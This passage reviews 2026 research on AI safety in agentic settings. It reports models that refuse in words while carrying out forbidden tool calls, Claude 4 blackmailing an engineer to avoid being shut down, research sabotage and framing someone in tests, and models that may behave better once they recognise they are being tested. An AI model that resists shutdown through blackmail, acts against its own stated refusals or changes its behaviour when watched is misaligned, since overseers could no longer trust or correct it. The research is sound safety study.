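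The researchers also found a direction in each model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat. In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was weaker when tools were available, and in all five, a weaker signal was associated with unsafe tool calls. Restoring the signal prevented some of these calls, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all.

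Larger commercial models show a similar gap. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. All six sometimes refused in words while carrying out the forbidden action through tool calls, and 219 such cases remained even with instructions to check that each action was authorised. Some of these cases may be less serious, because the refusal had to appear in the final message, after all tool calls. A model that looked up private records and then declined to reveal them would also count.

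Refusal training in plain text partly carries over to tool use. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, trained models to refuse in plain text and then gave them a tool for fetching web pages. In three models that still used the tool for harmless requests, harmful calls became less common but did not stop. A more direct approach is to train on agentic examples. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), this raised a small Qwen model's safety rate from 60.8% to 100% on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks. The rate rose only from 49.1% to 64.5% on another benchmark, and the model became less useful.

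### Claude 4 and the blackmail tests

Refusing a harmful request is fairly simple because the user asks for the harm. Anthropic's "agentic misalignment" tests place a model in a fictional company where nobody asks it to do harm. In one test, the model handles email and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed him.

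Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace Claude 4's misbehaviour in agentic settings to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough for earlier models used mainly for chat. In unfamiliar agentic settings, they argue, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They also considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or whether it had spread from other training, but further reinforcement learning reduced the behaviour instead of increasing it.

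They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that avoid the unethical act | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
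| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15% is surprising because every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. This is possibly because a response that ignores the temptation without comment fits both the rule "get on with the task" and the rule "do not blackmail people". A response that gives its reasons fits the first rule less well.

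The original diagnosis, a lack of tool use in the training data, cannot be the whole explanation. The advice conversations contain no tools, and the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the test. Their content seems to have mattered more than their format.

Training on situations close to the test can also hide misbehavior without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

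Two broader measures also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises, even though the tools were useless for the task, brought a small but significant improvement on the tests.

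### Dilemmas that a model writes for itself

Anthropic was studying its own model, but researchers at Apple and Johns Hopkins University have since obtained similar results with a different one. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.6-27B write its own training dilemmas from a statement of principles partly adapted from Claude's constitution. The dilemmas came in 7,137 pairs. Each pair differed in one fact, such as whether anyone had authorised the action, and that fact changed the right response, so a crude rule like "refuse anything that looks sensitive" would often fail on one of the two. The model also graded its own answers. All the training used single chat exchanges.

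| Test | Before | After training on selected answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in the agentic misalignment tests | 79.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| The same, with reasoning switched off | 84.0% | 38.4% | 32.5% |
| Harm score on AgentHarm | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Score on harmless versions of those tasks | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |

A curated safety dataset from other researchers lowered the first figure only to 27.2%. The amount of data mattered less than one might expect. The dilemmas came from 935 starting scenarios, and a quarter of the full dataset, covering the same scenarios, gave 1.1%.

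Much of the good behaviour disappeared when the model could not reason before acting, and the harm score on AgentHarm fell by only about a third. The blackmail tests also differed from the training dilemmas more in format than in subject, because the dilemmas included unauthorised actions by agents.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful about training on more tasks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, they argue that safe behaviour is inherently harder to extend to new tasks than ability is, because it depends on the task in a more complicated way. If a drone's destination changes slightly, the direct route also changes slightly, but the safe route may switch to the other side of a restricted area. They prove a version of this for a simple class of control problems, where the best safe controller can change much more sharply with the task than the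 best controller that ignores safety. In experiments with a simulated drone and a language-model agent, copying a safe teacher was about as easy as copying an unsafe one on the training tasks, but considerably harder on new tasks.

### The objection that the tests are artificial

The objection that researchers built these settings to produce failures is only partly fair for CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents generalise, and it already put the coin at the far right of every level, so the ambiguity was there before anyone looked for it. Still, the game shows only that goal misgeneralization can happen, not how often it happens elsewhere.

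The objection is stronger against the blackmail tests. Kutasov and colleagues themselves think that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. If so, a rate of 22% or 79% is weak evidence of what the same model would do in a real office. But a model that can mistake its situation for fiction could make the same mistake in real use. The tests of tool calls use more ordinary requests, and there is still a gap, although their tools are simulated too.

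Artificial tests can also make a model look better than it is, if the model recognises them and adjusts its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios. Those models could not have read about the scenarios, but they could still have noticed that a situation looked staged. Zhang and colleagues leave the effect of such awareness to future work, so some of the fall from 79.1% to 3.8% could reflect better recognition of tests.
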